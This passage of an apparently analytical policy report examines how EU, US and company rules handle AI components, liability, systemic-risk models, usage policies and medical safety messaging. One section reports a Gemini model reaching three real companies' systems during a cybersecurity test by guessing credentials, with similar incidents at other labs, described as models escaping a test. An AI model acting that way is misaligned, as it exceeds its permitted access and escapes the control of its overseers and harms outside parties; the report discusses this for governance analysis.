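If the supplier of a chat system has excluded high-risk use, a company that builds a recruiting tool on that system has no right to the supplier's help under Article 25(2). The company might still claim help under Article 25(4), because the chat system is now a component of a high-risk system. CERRE finds it unclear whether that claim would succeed, since Article 25(4) contains no exception for suppliers that have excluded high-risk use.

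A companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), recommends letting suppliers rule out high-risk use with a clear statement, unless they knew about the use and accepted it. A supplier that advertised its model to recruiters could not then rely on an exclusion in its terms. This is a fair compromise, because a supplier can hardly help with a use it has forbidden and does not know about. But a company that ignores the exclusion may then sell a high-stakes tool while knowing very little about the model inside it.

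Long supply chains cause a separate problem, because the recruiting company may have a contract with the chat system's provider but none with the developer of the underlying model. Schnurr therefore proposes that each company request information from its own supplier under their existing contract. This fails when an agent looks something up on a website, because the website's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using the site. The developer of a free model could also hardly sign a written agreement with everyone who downloads it, yet Article 25(4) exempts open-source components from this requirement only if they are not general-purpose models.

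### The FDA's master files

In its August discussion paper, the FDA suggests that model suppliers give information about the model to the agency instead of to the device maker. Suppliers can already send the agency confidential information about a component through its Device Master File programme, and the FDA asks whether to extend the programme to foundation models.

According to Hall Render, a model's developer, or a company whose platform offers the model, could voluntarily submit a file about it to the FDA. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failure modes, its results on healthcare tests and for different patient groups, and the developer's commitments about updates. A device maker could refer to the file in its own application if the holder gave permission. FDA reviewers could then read the information without the device maker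 seeing it.

MedTech Dive quotes a lawyer who compares this to gel capsules for drugs. The capsule's manufacturer may not want to tell a drug company exactly how it makes the capsule, but the FDA needs to know to assess the drug. A master file could also save work when fifty device makers use the same model, because the developer would describe the model only once.

Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own tool was safe and effective, because a model that calculates doses well in the developer's tests might do so badly in a tool whose form does not ask for the child's weight.

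The main weakness is that filing is voluntary. In questions quoted by Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Innolitics suggests that model developers could use openness to attract medical customers. That is plausible for a company that wants to sell to device makers, but less so for one that earns most of its money from a general chat assistant. The files are also still only an idea up for discussion.

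### A hospital update that endangers patients

An update that improves one component can make the whole system more dangerous. CERRE illustrates this with a hospital that uses four high-risk AI systems from different vendors for surgery, each of which has passed its own assessment.

| System | Task | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates the risk of death or major complications before surgery | Health records and initial test results |
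| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give | Vital signs and A's risk rating |
| C | Warns ward staff when a patient gets worse | Vital signs and A's risk class |
| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate of deterioration, among others |

The vendor of System A recalibrates it using data from more patients, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of change in advance, so the update is probably not a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment. But the vendors of B and C tested their systems with A's old scores.

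In an invented example, System A gives an 80-year-old patient a 12% risk of death or major complications before the update. System C treats anyone above 10% as high-risk and alerts nurses if the patient's heart rate reaches 110. After the update, A puts the same patient at 8%, which is more accurate but below C's threshold, so C waits until the heart rate reaches 130. If the patient starts bleeding internally, the nurses get the warning later, and D may already have suggested moving the patient out of intensive care.

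The ISO 26262 method could have prevented this. C's vendor would have stated that its alert thresholds assumed scores from the old version of A, and someone would have checked that assumption before installing the update. A's vendor would have had to announce the change without being asked, because C's vendor cannot ask about an update it has not heard of. Schnurr calls this an "information push".

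It is less clear who should do the checking. The hospital connected the four systems, so it is the closest thing to an integrator, but it may legally be only the deployer of four separately approved products. CERRE leaves this question to future guidance. The hospital is the only organisation that sees all four systems working together, so it should at least test the connections after each update. It could do that only if its contracts required vendors to announce updates and supply a test version in advance.

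### Swapping the model inside a product

In CERRE's recruitment example, the vendor of a tool that ranks job applicants replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether the tool needs a new assessment depends mainly on whether the original assessment accounted for such an update.

Providers can therefore decide how much freedom they have to update the model. A vendor might avoid a new assessment by covering later versions of the model in its original one, and providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance. A careful vendor would also set limits, such as requiring a new model to rank a fixed set of test applications at least as accurately as the old one for every group of applicants. CERRE suggests that authorities could also require periodic reassessments, in case many small updates add up to a substantial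 change.

This vendor at least decides when to make the swap. A company that uses a model through an API may find that the developer has already changed it. The FDA is asking how device makers should detect such changes, and Covington gives contracts and technical controls as examples. In 2024, Innolitics proposed repeating the same performance test every night and comparing the results. This would quickly reveal a large drop in accuracy but could easily miss an error in a kind of case the test did not include.

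According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering a range of responses to changes, from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. Advance authorisation is possible only if the manufacturer can keep using the old version while it waits. A contract that fixes the version is therefore more useful than a promise to announce updates, although the developer will eventually want to stop running old models.

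### Liability for a defective component

Information duties are meant to prevent injuries. Product liability law determines who pays when injuries happen, and so also gives suppliers a financial reason to look for faults.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 rules. Member states must put the Directive into national law by the same date. Governments often miss such deadlines, and an injured person generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a company, so the new rights may start later in some countries than in others.

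Under the Directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a defective component made the product defective, the component's manufacturer is liable as well, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. A component can be intangible, so a model built into a dosing tool could qualify.

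Suppose the tool recommends ten times the right dose and a child suffers liver damage. The parents could sue the software company that made the tool, and also the model's developer if the model's error made the tool defective. The developer would have a defence if the fault lay in the tool's design, for instance because the software company had removed the step that checks the child's weight.

The parents could hardly prove a fault inside a model they cannot inspect. Under the Directive, however, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

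The Directive considers how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, not only the purpose its manufacturer has stated. A statement excluding medical use could therefore help keep an assistant out of the AI Act's high-risk tier without fully protecting its developer from a claim. But the Directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A job applicant rejected by a faulty ranking tool could not claim for the lost job alone and would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

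### Parts that answer differently each time

Critics of the component approach can object that nobody can specify a model's behaviour the way a supplier specifies a chip's. An engineer can measure a chip's recovery time, but a model may answer two versions of the same question differently, and no specification could list every question. Lenz's criticism that the FDA's paper gives no help with design requirements points to the same difficulty.

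A product maker can partly avoid this by specifying what it needs the model to do in one product. The dosing company could use the model only to find the medicine and the child's weight in a parent's message. It could test the model on thousands of messages, ask the parent to confirm the weight, and use ordinary software to calculate the dose. The clearance of UpDoc, which combines a language model with fixed dosing rules, suggests that regulators can accept such a design.

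Treating the model as a component works much less well when the product depends on the model's judgement. A recruiting company cannot replace the ranking of candidates with a simple formula, because there is no agreed right answer to check it against. The company can test whether the ranking changes when only an applicant's name changes, but a tool could pass that test and still rank the wrong people highest. Regulators should therefore expect more evidence as a product leaves more of the decision to the model.

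### Suppliers' secrets

Model developers also have reasons to withhold information. Competitors could copy their methods, and attackers could exploit a published list of weaknesses. Schnurr warns that if disclosure duties are uncertain or excessive, suppliers may stop serving high-risk products, including medical ones that could do a lot of good.

Schnurr proposes sharing information according to its sensitivity. A supplier could publish a model's purpose and main functions, share its test results with customers under a confidentiality agreement, and show its most sensitive records only to a regulator or a trusted third party. Article 25(4) does not yet provide a clear basis for informing a regulator instead of the customer, so the Commission would have to explain when doing so is enough.

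Device makers can do without many of these secrets. The dosing company needs to know that the model sometimes misreads decimal points, but it does not need the model's source code. Schnurr suggests that the more a component influences a product's risks, the more information the customer should be able to ask for, so the developer of a model that chooses a dose should give its customer far more information than the developer of one that only corrects spelling. A small company may still be unable to get this information from a large developer, which could refuse to sell to it.

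### Assistants without an integrator

The component approach helps people least when they use a chat assistant directly. When a parent asks ChatGPT about paracetamol, no software company has chosen a medical purpose, checked the model's limits against it and tested the result.

One reply is that the developer integrates its own model. OpenAI wrote ChatGPT's standing instructions, designed its interface and connected it to medical records. It already has all the information that a dosing company would have to request, so trade secrets are not an obstacle. This is a good reason to expect OpenAI to test ChatGPT's health answers as a finished product. But being the integrator does not place ChatGPT in a risk tier, because Article 25 and the FDA's master files both depend on someone already making a high-risk system or a medical device.

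Product liability does not depend on a risk tier, so it might help the parent more. However, according to the new Directive's recitals, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice decided under the old rules that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it printed a health tip that injured a reader. The tip recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes.

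OpenAI could argue that a wrong dose is likewise only bad information. The parent could reply that the newspaper merely printed a tip that a person had written, whereas ChatGPT is software that worked out the wrong dose itself. The parent seems to have the better argument, but no court has yet had a chance to decide the question under the new Directive.

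## Rules on the model and its developer

A parent who asks a chat assistant about paracetamol deals directly with the developer, so duties that suppliers owe to product makers don't help. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have also given developers duties based on what their models can do or how large the company is, regardless of what people use the models for. These laws aim mainly at large-scale dangers, such as biological weapons.

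### How the EU identifies the models

The AI Act's criterion of "significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models add a numerical threshold. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Every provider of such a model must document it, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

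Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the threshold.

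According to EUbusiness, the provider must notify the AI Office of such a model without delay, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, for instance because it has many business users.

Article 55 requires providers in this group to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply. The 2025 Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

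- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a model provider itself. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original. Suppose the maker of a children's dosing tool trains the larger model from the example on another 100 million tokens of medical text. This takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, while the threshold is 4 × 10²⁴, roughly 67,000 times as much. The threshold spares small companies from documenting a model they did not build, but it does not measure how much risk they have added, and even such light training could change the model's answers about doses.

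### The first months of enforcement

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

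The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports more than 30 recipients. The EU's technology commissioner told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

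*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents. By October, the EU was investigating those two companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The doubt arises because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. As of early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined any model provider.

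The AI Office also has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for staff working on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

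Still, supervising a few dozen developers is a much smaller job than supervising every employer and hospital that uses their models. National authorities will do most of the supervision of these users, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. This is a practical argument for model-level rules, even if they cover fewer kinds of harm.

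### California, New York and rules for companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model. The law also protects employees who warn about serious dangers.

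Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a particular kind of danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with an agreement to amend it along Californian lines.

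| | EU systemic-risk rules | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Much the same group as in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
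| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |

The revenue test makes SB 53 partly a rule about companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, goes further and proposes regulating the largest AI developers as companies, with rules triggered by a measure such as total spending on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many of the risks come from how a developer conducts its business as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and what it does with unreleased models. A compute threshold for individual models also becomes outdated quickly, because developers can now improve a model by using more compute after the initial training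 or while it answers.

The incidents at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic support this proposal because they happened during testing. A rule that applies only after a model is released might not cover them, but a rule on the company could cover its testing practices. The main drawback is that a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply enough to stay below any spending threshold. The rules might also cover a large company's harmless projects, although a regulator could exempt those.

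### Compute as a measure of danger

Wang and colleagues, who called rules on whole models "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", argue that compute and size are poor proxies for harm. A threshold based on either misses small harmful systems, such as bots that spread misinformation, and can cover harmless ones, such as large climate models. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute.

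Wang and colleagues also warn that companies may change their methods to avoid a technical rule without reducing the danger. EU legislation on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with similar traits. Wang and colleagues consider the risks of these crops comparable to those of recombinant DNA crops, or possibly greater. An AI developer could similarly keep a training run just below 10²⁵ operations and improve the model by other means.

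Other research supports the claim that thresholds miss small systems. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined several low-compute models that people have exploited or could exploit to cause harm, all of them below the EU threshold. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that even logistic regression, a simple statistical method, can discriminate severely in hiring or lending. The paper accepts compute as a rough proxy for some catastrophic risks but recommends using several criteria and regulating finished systems as well as models.

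The objection is weaker against the EU's rules than against a law that relied on compute alone. The Act's compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so a climate model would not qualify however much compute it used. Compute would be a very poor way to find unfair hiring tools, but the Act covers hiring software in a separate tier, where Annex III makes it high-risk even if it runs on a logistic regression.

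### Dangers without a deployer

Rules on uses work poorly when the user is a criminal or when, as in the Gemini incident, there is no outside user. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will not register as a deployer, follow the instructions or assign a competent person to oversee the work. But the developer can test the model for this ability and add safeguards before releasing it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and resistance to shutdown among the risks that task-specific systems do not carry.

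Wang and colleagues accept part of this reply. They would allow technical thresholds as a last resort if three conditions are met:

1. Rules on uses and consequences cannot deal with the risk in practice.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

They treat biological weapons as a serious candidate, because waiting for proof of harm could mean waiting for a pandemic. But turning capability into a weapon takes biological materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so governments can also screen orders for dangerous materials and license the researchers who handle them. These measures would also work against an attacker using a small model.

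Compute is most useful for deciding which models to test, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Test results are a better basis for choosing safeguards, since a smaller model that can help with weapons might need more of them than a large model that can't. The EU's presumption partly works this way because providers can challenge it, but the Commission still has to notice a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

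### Making the company manage its own risks

These laws leave many details to the developer, which assesses its own model's risks and decides how to reduce them. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and Colton Crum, a computer scientist, call this approach management-based regulation. In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), they compare a foundation model to a Swiss army knife and argue that no single rule can suit all its uses. They consider several other approaches and find each too limited to be the main one.

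Fixed rules specify exactly how a company must design its product. To write them, a regulator would have to predict the uses of a model whose abilities often surprise its developer. Such rules can also backfire. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum give the example of banning racial data from AI systems. A model could still discriminate by using postcodes, and the developer might find this harder to detect without the data.

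Performance standards specify a result and let the company decide how to achieve it. They work for car brakes, where a tester can measure stopping distance, but the regulator has to know in advance which results matter. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a foundation model to take orders. A standard for accurate orders would not address the danger if customers started asking the model about life-threatening allergies.

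Liability does not require the regulator to predict anything, but it applies only after an injury. Victims may struggle to prove what caused the harm or which company was responsible, and uncertainty about how a court will decide weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Very strict liability could also discourage useful products. Coglianese and Crum would keep liability alongside performance standards for narrow uses and disclosure requirements.

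Under management-based regulation, the company has to look for possible harms, write a plan to reduce them, carry it out, check the results and revise the plan. For a chat assistant, this could include asking experts to provoke dangerous answers and giving users a way to report errors. Article 9 of the AI Act already requires a similar process for high-risk systems.

Coglianese and Crum cite precedents in food safety, pollution, accident prevention and the security of chemical plants. Factories in these industries differ too much to follow one set of instructions. Coglianese and Crum also cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in US states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after safety planning was introduced.

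These precedents are encouraging, but food safety regulators had advantages that an AI regulator lacks. Laboratories can test food for bacteria, and health authorities count outbreaks, but nobody keeps a comparable count of injuries from chat assistants. The FDA's rule on fruit juice, the subject of one of the studies, also combines the required plan with a strict performance standard, under which producers must reduce the most relevant germ 100,000-fold. The rule's success is therefore weaker evidence for planning alone than it first appears.

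### What stops it becoming paperwork

A company could complete risk assessments without changing anything it does. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may "go through the motions" and conclude that regulators or independent auditors must check their work. Checking requires money, technical staff and experts in many fields, because an auditor who understands cyberattacks may know little about children's medicine. Regulators must also act quickly when a new danger appears.

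The auditor needs to test the model as well as read the plan. If a developer reports that its assistant handles emergencies safely, an outside tester could test it on cases the developer has never seen. The AI Office can do this for systemic risks because it can demand access to models. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, so it will have to choose its tests carefully.

Companies should also have to compare their plans with what happens after release. Coglianese and Crum point to an anonymous reporting system for dangerous behaviour by pilots and suggest a central system for AI incidents. The AI Office has channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A false risk assessment could become much riskier for a company if an employee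 who knows that managers ignored a failed test can report it.

A few fixed requirements would make empty plans easier to spot. Coglianese and Crum allow for such requirements where the problem and a good response are well known. For example, a regulator could require an assistant to offer a crisis hotline when someone asks for instructions for self-harm. It could also require developers to test a model's doses for common children's medicines at several body weights and publish the error rate. That test would cover only a small part of medicine, but a developer could not meet the requirement with general statements about safety.

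### One wrong dose

Suppose a chat assistant available in the EU tells a parent to give a child ten times the right dose of paracetamol, and the child suffers liver damage. The assistant runs on its developer's own model, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold, and the developer has signed the Code of Practice.

| Duty | Does it help with the wrong dose? |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI | Slightly, if it makes the parent check the dose |
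| Document the model and inform companies that build on it | Hardly, because no other company is involved |
| Adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content | No |
| Protect the model against theft | No |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them | Only if the developer treats dosing errors as a systemic risk |
| Report serious incidents | Possibly, but only after the injury |

The duty to test for systemic risks could do the most good, but it is doubtful whether it applies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) criticises the Code for leaving hallucination, the invention of false information, off its list of systemic risks. A developer could still treat dosing errors as a systemic risk, because the Act's definition mentions public health and harm that spreads at scale. Errors by an assistant that gives medical advice to millions of people could plausibly meet that definition.

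The same definition also supports the opposite view, because a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A wrong dose comes from a lack of ability, and a weaker model would probably make the mistake more often. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that smaller models outside the tier can be just as misleading. If the parent had used one of those, the model's provider would not have had to assess systemic risks.

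The reporting duty is more likely to apply. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health, and the Code gives signatories 15 days to report such harm after learning that their model was involved. But the hospital may never ask where the dose came from, and the parents may not think to tell the developer. Even a prompt report would come too late for this child, and it would help other children only if the developer found and fixed the cause.

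California's SB 53 would not treat this injury as a catastrophic risk, even if it happened many times. If wrong answers seriously injured one in a million of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week (an invented rate), 300 people would be hurt every week. But no single incident would injure more than 50 people, so the law would not require the developer to address the problem in its framework.

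The broader duty that Coglianese and Crum recommend would cover dosing errors without these legal arguments. The developer knows that people ask about medicines, so it would have to include such errors in its plan, test for them and act on the results. The AI Act requires this kind of risk management only for high-risk systems, and the assistant may not be one.

The parent can complain to the AI Office, which supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. To succeed, the parent would have to identify a duty that the developer had breached. If the assistant was not high-risk and had disclosed that it was AI, the wrong dose alone might not breach the Act.

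## Sorting uses at the point of access

Rules on products and models treat a request for a birthday poem and a parent's question about paracetamol alike if both go to the same assistant. The company that runs the assistant could treat them differently, because it receives every request and usually knows something about the account that sent it. A regulator normally sees neither the requests nor the account details.

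The company could set the tier per account, for instance by giving verified security researchers more freedom than other users. It could sell a separate edition to hospitals or law firms. Or it could examine each request and apply stricter rules to those that look high-stakes. AI companies already do some of this under their usage policies, which customers accept when they use a model.

### What usage policies require

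Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains something close to a private risk tier. The current version, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, lists eleven "High-risk Areas", including medical, legal and financial advice, credit, housing, employment and public benefits. If someone uses Anthropic's model Claude to make a recommendation in one of these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it or leads to a decision. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved.

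Under Anthropic's policy, a recruiter who ranks forty CVs with Claude has to review the ranking and tell the applicants about it, regardless of what Anthropic says about hiring in its marketing. These duties resemble a deployer's duties under Article 26 of the AI Act, but they already apply and don't depend on how the Act classifies Claude. They help the applicants less than a law would, because the policy is an agreement between Anthropic and its customers that a rejected applicant probably can't enforce.

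Some of the details depend on how severe an error would be. An insurer may let Claude approve a claim without human review, because a mistake would cost the insurer money but not hurt the claimant. A human must review a rejection. If Claude controls a device that gives patients drugs, the device itself or a separate controller must enforce the dose limit.

The policy also excludes general information, wellness content, and cases where the model applies a fixed formula without judging the individual. A company probably wouldn't need a professional to review every answer if Claude only read a parent's message and ordinary software calculated the dose. If Claude chose the dose, the company would need that reviewer. The policy is less clear about a parent who asks Claude directly. Medication doses are on the high-risk list and the policy covers individual users, but the parent is both the user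 and the person relying on the advice, and hardly any parent will find a pharmacist to review the answer first.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The previous version, from October 2025, prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without mentioning tools for others. ChatGPT kept answering medical and legal questions, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* explained, although many users had thought it would stop. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* described the 2025 change as essentially an attempt to limit liability, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* took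 a similar view.

The new wording makes sense for the parent, who no longer appears to break a rule by asking about a dose. Oddly, though, a small company that builds a dosing chatbot on OpenAI's model must involve a licensed professional, while OpenAI can answer the same parent through ChatGPT without one, because the policy applies only to OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI also prohibits customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as employment, housing, credit and medicine. Police and national security agencies need its approval to use its services for their work.

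### Verified accounts and professional editions

For some sensitive work, the companies base access on who the customer is. Anthropic blocks certain requests about cyberattacks and the life sciences, but customers can apply to its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic can also agree to different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners for particular uses.

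| Control | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's high-risk requirements | Anyone who uses Claude for recommendations in the eleven areas | Have a qualified person review them and disclose the use of AI |
| OpenAI's rule on licensed advice | Customers who build or offer tools for others | Involve a licensed professional |
| OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions | Customers who automate them | Have a human review them |
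| Anthropic's verification programmes | Customers who want adjusted safeguards | Apply and meet the eligibility criteria |
| OpenAI's exceptions | Selected partners | Follow the agreed conditions |

The companies enforce all of these rules themselves. They monitor use and can suspend accounts, and OpenAI hears appeals against its own decisions. Neither policy provides for an outside audit. OpenAI's policy also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", which could discourage independent researchers from checking whether the controls work.

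Verifying users works well for a security laboratory, whose staff do similar work every day. It is less informative about how a hospital will use a model, because a doctor may use the same account to check a dose and to write a leaving card. A separate edition helps only if people use it for the right tasks. Users who had OpenAI's separate health space still held most of their health conversations outside it.

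### Filtering a million requests

Sorting by request doesn't rely on the user to choose the right product. In the invented example, an assistant gets 1,000,000 requests a day, and 10,000 of them lead to a serious decision. Suppose the provider adds a filter that reads each request and flags those that look high-stakes. Suppose it catches 95% of the high-stakes requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

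- It correctly flags 95% of 10,000 requests, or 9,500.
- It wrongly flags 2% of 990,000 requests, or 19,800.
- It flags 29,300 requests in total, of which about 32% are high-stakes.
- It misses 500 high-stakes requests.

The filter classifies about 98% of requests correctly, but two thirds of its flags are wrong because ordinary requests outnumber high-stakes ones by 99 to 1. If only 1,000 of the million requests were high-stakes, more than 95% of its flags would be wrong.

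The provider's response to a flag matters as much as the filter's accuracy. The model errs in 2% of serious decisions, or 200 a day. The filter flags 190 of these and misses 10. The table adds three more invented assumptions: one in ten people who see a warning notice the error, a human check takes five minutes, and the checker finds 90% of the errors.

| Response to a flag | Errors stopped, out of 200 | Daily cost |
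|---|---|---|
| Warning | 19 | 29,300 warnings, of which 19,800 are unnecessary |
| Human check | 171 | About 2,440 hours of work, and a delay for every flagged user |
| Refusal | 190 | 9,310 correct answers to serious questions withheld, and 19,800 other requests refused |

Human checks stop nine times as many errors as warnings do, but they would require about 305 people working eight-hour days. At the same rates, checking the 2.5 billion messages a day that ChatGPT handled in 2025 would take more than 760,000 people. Qualified review is realistic for a hospital or a law firm, which already employs the reviewers, but not for every member of the public who asks a free assistant about a medicine.

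Refusal stops the most errors, but the provider withholds 49 correct answers to serious questions for each error it stops. In the example, a wrong answer to such a question causes 10,000 units of harm. If a correct answer does more than about 204 units of good, and the person can't get it elsewhere, refusing does more harm than good. This calculation leaves out the 19,800 people whose ordinary requests the filter flagged by mistake.

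A provider can also respond to a flag by making the assistant more careful. The assistant could ask for the child's age and weight, check the result against a fixed maximum dose, and tell the parent which symptoms need a doctor. These steps do little harm when the flag is wrong. But they work only if someone has tested them, and the provider can later remove them if it finds them annoying or expensive.

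### Whether warnings last

Voluntary safeguards can easily disappear, as medical disclaimers have. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released from 2022 to 2025. They compiled 500 medical questions from common internet searches, divided equally among symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results, and used 500 images each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin. Between February and April 2025, they submitted each question or image three times to every model that could handle it.

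In answers to the medical questions, disclaimers became much rarer with each year's models:

| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers were not concentrated where a mistake would be most dangerous. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medication safety. Even before the decline, they were rare in answers about medication. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, included them in 80.7% of its mental health answers but only 0.3% of its medication answers.

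Sharma and colleagues report that the share of images for which models included disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type, and a simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%, which is still a decline but a much smaller one.

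Sharma and colleagues counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. They did not count "See your doctor", although it may be more useful to a parent than "I am an AI".

Later results look much better under a broader definition. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave four models 227 questions from real patients in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms persisted or got worse. All four models gave stronger advice in more urgent cases. DeepSeek-V3, the only model with publicly downloadable weights, was less consistent, with an explicit or urgent referral in 74% of its answers, compared with 88% or 89% for the others.

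Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on back pain in November 2025. They found advice to consult a doctor in 82.8% of text answers but only 28% of answers about medical images. The second figure is a weak estimate because it comes from five deliberately difficult cases.

Different definitions do not explain every contrast between studies. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of hip X-rays, also counted explicit statements that the model could not give formal medical advice. It found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, whereas Sharma and colleagues rarely found them in that model's answers about images. The wording of the questions or the way the researchers accessed the model may explain the difference.

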